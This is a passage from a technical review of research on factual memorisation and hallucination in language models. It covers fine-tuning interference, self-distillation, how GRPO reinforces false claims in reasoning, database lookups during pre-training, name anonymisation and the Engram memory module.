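But $S$ is only a rough guide, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which condition does more harm, not how much. Even that prediction fails if we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps. With a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers give an $S$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 invented names can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the invented names. The measured similarities probably reflect features that all name vectors share, which would make the identifiers look closer to real cities than they are in the memory.

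### Holding the answers in place

The researchers' main remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass over the known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. Then they train on the full mixture with an added penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's output probabilities and the current model's. The model can still learn the new answers, but the penalty discourages other changes in its probabilities.

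| Training method | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, at its best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 and worked similarly well in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. According to the linear-memory account, this is because limiting the weights restrains harmful and harmless changes alike, while the interference appears in the scores of competing answers. Consistent with this account, a penalty on only the 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

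Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. This is weaker evidence, because the test had only 229 questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered six fewer of them correctly than the base model did.

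### Less attention to the name

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another change that could cause such errors. The researchers continued pre-training a Qwen model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about people's birth years, death years, majors and universities. When all the majors in the training data were new to the model, for example, its accuracy on majors it had learned earlier fell by more than half. It also got worse at questions about real people and things. The harm was much smaller when the training data included some known facts of the same type, even with the same number of new ones.

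As the errors increased, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, and presumably relied more on the wording of the question. Training on a few known facts at the end restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

This could be an alternative to the interference explanation or a consequence of it. Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP layers, and their model forgot just as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore does not require changing the attention weights. But the attention patterns could still have shifted, because they also depend on vectors that the MLP layers alter.

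### Evidence for a habit of guessing

Testing for a habit of guessing requires looking at how a model answers when it lacks the facts. To do this, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, filtered 3,468 ordinary instruction-tuning examples, removing claims that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could not recall. Another language model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. The researchers kept a claim if at least two of the questions got a right answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed.

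The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims made by the model trained on the original examples and 56.2% of those made by the model trained on the filtered examples. But the number of people the model declined to write about rose from 4 to 252 with filtering, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Filtering removed so much from some examples that the researchers' method could turn them into refusals, so the training may have directly taught the model to decline.

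An older filtering method, which removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability, gives clearer evidence. The resulting model declined to answer only three times. It made about as many supported claims as before (5,043), but their share of all claims rose to 45.1% because the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100. Training on examples that go beyond a model's knowledge does seem to teach it to make claims beyond that knowledge, and this can happen alongside interference.

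### What fine-tuning reveals about pre-trained memory

These experiments show that teaching a model new facts can interfere with those it learned in pre-training, and that a model does not store facts about similar names separately. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may only block recall of a fact without erasing it, as Palit and colleagues found with invented biographies.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how facts compete during pre-training. Similar names probably interfere with each other there too, since the network and the form of its updates are the same. But the 15-point loss in fine-tuning can't be used to estimate the size of that interference, because forgetting was much milder in Chang and colleagues' ordinary pre-training mixture.

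### Rewarding a model's own false claims

In these studies, the new facts came from training data that people chose. In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn false claims that it made up itself. Atmakuru and Goyal studied a common method called GRPO in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026). For each question, the model makes eight attempts, thinking before each answer. A program rewards the attempts with the right final answer, and training then makes every token in those attempts more probable, including any false claims in the thinking.

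The researchers trained six open Qwen and Olmo models on two sets of questions. The QuALITY questions are about 265 stories and articles. The researchers first gave the models an extra round of pre-training on these texts, then had them answer without seeing the text. The TriviaQA questions cover general knowledge, most of which was already in the models' original pre-training data. In a sample of attempts with right answers, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' thinking contained a false claim, depending on the model and the question set.

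Atmakuru and Goyal turned one false claim from each selected attempt into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as the "right" answer and three other options. They saved eight copies of each model during training, as well as the one they started from, and calculated a memorisation score for each claim $h$:

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the last copy saved before the model made the claim, $T$ is 8, and $a$ is 1 if a copy chooses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model makes a claim just after the fifth copy. If that copy does not choose the claim, but two of the three later copies do, the score is 2/3. The researchers averaged the scores over all the claims and multiplied by 100:

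| | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| False claims from rewarded attempts | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| False claims about questions outside the training data | 0.47 | −0.13 |

The models became more likely to choose the false claims that training had reinforced, and hardly more likely to choose others. Claims from attempts with wrong final answers also scored close to zero or below. The models had produced those claims during training too, so their low scores are good evidence that the reward caused the effect.

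The models memorised false claims they had retracted as strongly as those they had not. In the paper's example, a model says that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself and gives the right answer. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces the false sentence along with the correction. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model.

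Claims from harder questions generally had higher scores, possibly because GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same question. It usually subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a single right attempt out of eight gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are right, each gets only 0.38. Training therefore reinforces the false claims in a lucky guess about seven times as strongly when it is the only right attempt on a hard question as when it is one of seven on an easy question.

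The effect lasted through a second round of training. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, similar to Kaplan and colleagues' remedy, lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, but its weight was just 0.001. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reinforcement than before.

Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the scores do not measure how often the models would repeat these claims to users. Most of the questions also did not list the true answer as an option. Of 200 TriviaQA questions that the researchers checked, 39 did. On those 39, the models chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after, while their choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14.

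Some of the false associations existed before reinforcement learning. Just before it began, the models chose their own false claims on TriviaQA 35% to 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Reinforcement learning strengthened these associations, but the experiment doesn't show whether they came from false text in the corpus, interference between true facts or earlier post-training.

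## Changing what a model memorises

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter a model that has already memorised part of its corpus, so researchers have to change what a model stores during pre-training to find out whether that memorisation causes false statements. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* by moving facts into a database that the model learns to search as it writes. In theory this should help, because the weights no longer have to store facts they have no room for, as Xu and colleagues also point out.

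### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Each fact in the database consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15, 1769. To find such facts in text, the researchers had GPT-4o mark up a small set of passages with a lookup before each fact. GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so it inserted some lookups that a model reading from left to right could not have anticipated. The researchers trained a second model on these passages and removed the 10% of lookups that this model predicted least well. They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the cleaned passages and used it to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

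A marked-up sentence contains the value twice, once as the result of the lookup and once in the sentence itself:

| Part of the text | Source when the model writes | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Model | Yes |
| Opening marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Model | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" as the result | Database | No |
| Closing marker | Program | No |
| "August 15, 1769" in the sentence | Model | Yes |

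The training loss is the usual one, with a switch $m_t$ for each token:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The switch is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. The date in the sentence still counts towards the loss, but the model has just read it and can copy it. Once the model has learned to copy, it gives the date a probability close to 1. The gradient from the date is then close to zero, so training does little to store the link between Napoleon and the date in the weights. Instead, the model has to learn when to look something up and how to word the query.

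When the trained model writes the opening marker, an entity and a relation, a program turns this query into a vector and searches the database for the most similar entry. The program inserts that entry's value, or "unknown" if no entry is similar enough, and the model continues writing. One obituary is enough to add Marta Kovalenko's birthday to such a database, but a model may need many exposures to the date to store it in its weights.

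### With the database and without it

Zhao and colleagues trained four models with lookups, ranging from 124 million to 382 million parameters, and ordinary models of the same designs on the same text without lookups. They compared the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. When the lookup models generated their own queries, their perplexity was about 2 points lower on average than that of the ordinary models, and 6.3 instead of 7.7 for the largest. However, the researchers placed the lookups where they appeared in the marked-up text, which also gave the models a cue that a fact was coming.

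They then measured how often the models stated facts correctly. The table gives the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported, the share of Wikipedia sentences from the T-REx dataset that the models completed correctly, and accuracy on PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects.

| | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
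| Model with lookups, 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With its database, the small model came close to a model about 18 times its size on two of the tests and beat it on the third. The tests favoured lookups, because the researchers made the lookup markers more probable when the model wrote biographies and forced a lookup at the gap in each T-REx sentence. The scores therefore show how well the model can use a database, but are weaker evidence of whether it searches at the right moments.

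The results without the database give the best evidence of what caused the improvement. The model's T-REx score fell well below the ordinary model's, which suggests that it had stored fewer facts, although it could still recall or guess many answers. But storing less did not make its biographies more truthful. Without their database, the models did slightly better than the ordinary models at two of the four sizes and worse at the other two, and at least 85% of the claims were unsupported every time. A model that has memorised little about a person still writes a fluent biography and makes up the details. The comparison is a little unfair, since these models had not been trained to state facts without lookups, but it suggests that the improvement came from having the right text available.

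Such text can also help a model without changing what it has memorised. When Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2 four relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, its accuracy on PopQA rose from 19.1% to 37.5%. Their own lookup model of that size scored 52.0%, but it had also trained on the Wikipedia corpus eight times.

The researchers also tried moving only some of the facts to the database, starting with those that an ordinary model predicted least well. In a model with 176 million parameters, moving the harder half of the facts gave most of the benefit. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 10.1% with no lookups to 26.1% with that half in the database and 30.6% with all of the facts there.

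### Deleting a fact

If a fact is only in the database, deleting the entry should remove it from the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, fine-tuned it on the authors, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.31) between the resulting model and one never trained on those authors, and the deletion did not lower the model's general performance. NPO, a method that removes facts by retraining the weights, also passed the test, but it reduced the model's general performance score from 0.60 to 0.45.

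This is good evidence that leaving the values out of the loss kept them out of the weights. The model's loss on those values also stayed high throughout training, while it fell quickly in ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment rested on the assumption that the database held every fact about the authors. In a real corpus, the mark-up would miss some mentions of a fact, and the model could learn the fact from those.

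Deleting a fact also does not teach the model to admit that it doesn't know it. The researchers did not train the model to handle the word "unknown", so it may invent an answer instead.

### Failed lookups and extra computing

The same problem arises when a lookup returns the wrong thing. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model asked for the manager under whom he became a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", and the model wrote "Shinji Ono". (The ordinary model of the same size described Ko Itakura as a pop album.)

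Zhao and colleagues checked 50 T-REx examples by hand and found that 64% of the lookups matched exactly. In 18%, the sentence gave too little context for a good query, and in 10% the database had no suitable entry. The other 8% involved ambiguous queries or several matching entries. These errors are easier to trace than errors in the weights, because anyone can read the query and the value it returned.

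The method also needs more computation. Marking up the corpus took $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ for training the ordinary 382-million-parameter model. Training with lookups took another $6.3 \times 10^{19}$, for a total of about 3.2 times that of ordinary training. A larger model could reuse the same marked-up text, so the mark-up would be a smaller part of its total. Each token also took 2.2 times as long to generate.

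It is unclear how well the method would work in a large assistant. The largest model trained this way from the start has 382 million parameters and used only Wikipedia as training data. Tests of general language ability showed no loss, but both kinds of model scored only about 7 points above chance, so a loss would have been hard to detect. Many kinds of knowledge also cannot be written as an entity, a relation and a value.

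### Hiding names during pre-training

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) also left facts out of the weights, but did so by replacing names in the training text with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "PERSON74 was born in". A placeholder stands for the same name throughout one document but for different names in different documents, so the model can't build up knowledge about anyone. But dates and numbers stayed in the text, and the program that detects names missed about 13% of the names.

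They trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text, and ordinary models on the original. When given no evidence, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, correctly answered 33.8% of the questions in LAMA, a set of factual fill-in questions. The anonymised model correctly answered 3.7%. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because the researchers also replaced the names in the questions, and a model asked where PERSON74 was born can't use the person's name to recall the answer.

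The anonymised models did better when given text to read. In the next test, a search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. In FEVER, the last row, the models judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

| | Score, ordinary | Score, anonymised | Abstentions, ordinary | Abstentions, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
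| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

If we read the scores as the percentage of all questions answered correctly, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from about 37% to 20%. Roughly 11 points of that fall came from more right answers and 7 from more abstentions, so abstentions account for less than half of the improvement.

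Abstention training gave a similar result. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on some of the LAMA questions, this time with evidence, and tested it on others. They replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" and fine-tuned it again. Averaged over five model designs, the anonymised models were then right in 73.6% of the answers they gave, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary models. They also answered slightly more of all the questions correctly, 22.8% compared with 19.9%, so their greater reliability did not come only from declining more questions.

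In another test, searching was optional. On Natural Questions, the rate of answers unsupported by the evidence was 21.5% for the ordinary model and 13.2% for the anonymised one. But the anonymised model searched on 56% of the questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, so it more often had relevant text to read.

It is less clear whether missing knowledge caused these improvements. As a control, the researchers trained a model on text with names replaced by random ones of the same type. This also breaks the link between people and facts, yet it raised the Natural Questions score only from 35.7 to 38.1. The random names may have held the score down by teaching false associations. But the placeholders may also make the task easier, because each is a single token that the model can copy from a passage, while an ordinary model has to spell out a full name. The relative gain was much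 smaller on FEVER (6%, compared with 20% and 26% on the other two sets), where the answer is a verdict rather than a name. A cleaner test would use real names and compare models that read the same passages, answer the same share of questions and differ only in what they have memorised.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models may do worse than ordinary ones when a search finds nothing useful. The program gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model has to work out from the text that both refer to the same person. The models in the study were trained on at most 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a current corpus.

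### Storing fewer facts, but storing them better

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) took the opposite approach, keeping facts in the weights and improving how training uses the space. They measured the information in stored facts and compared a model's accuracy with the highest its capacity would allow. Accuracy fell short of that limit whenever the facts in the training data contained more information than the model could hold. The shortfall was larger when some facts appeared much more often than others.

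A model can waste its capacity by spreading it over too many facts. As an extreme case, suppose a model has 8,500 bits for birthdays, ignoring the memory needed for names. At 8.5 bits each, it can store 1,000 birthdays exactly. If it spreads the same bits evenly over 2,000 people, each gets 4.25 bits, enough to narrow the 365 dates to about 19. If it then guesses among those at random, it gets only about 100 of the 2,000 birthdays right. An ideal learner would divide its memory better, and the bounds in *The Cost of Compression* suggest that extra facts need not raise such a learner's overall error rate. The lost accuracy comes from how ordinary training uses the available memory.

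Ye and colleagues use only the training loss to choose which training data to keep, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more even. On partly artificial data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. If capacity grows in proportion to size, the larger model could have stored far more facts, so something other than capacity, such as too few exposures, probably limited it.

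Pruning is worthwhile only if the model can't store all the facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on 83,000 people instead of 128,000, it recalled slightly more about each person but far fewer facts in total. Storing more facts also does not guarantee fewer false statements. The model doesn't learn about the people whom pruning removes, and pruning doesn't train it to decline questions about them.

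### A lookup table inside the network

A developer can also give the network more room for facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek. Engram hashes the last few tokens, such as "Space Needle", to find rows in a large table of trained vectors. It multiplies the vectors it finds by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when they fit the context better, and adds the result to the model's running vector. The network can therefore look up information about a familiar phrase instead of using several layers to reconstruct it.

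Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computing. Engram raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 4.0 on CMMLU, its Chinese counterpart. Scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tests, rose by 5.0 points, so the benefit was not specific to facts. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of hallucination, because the model only has to choose from the answers it is given. Even with 100 billion parameters, Engram's table can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory and slow the model by less than 3%.

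Unlike the database of Zhao and colleagues, Engram's table is trained through ordinary next-token prediction, and its entries are vectors that people can't directly read or correct. Different phrases can also share a row, although using several hash functions reduces the confusion. Because the hash functions produce a row for every phrase, the table returns a vector even for a name that never appeared in training, where a database could return "unknown". The model therefore has to learn when to ignore the vector.
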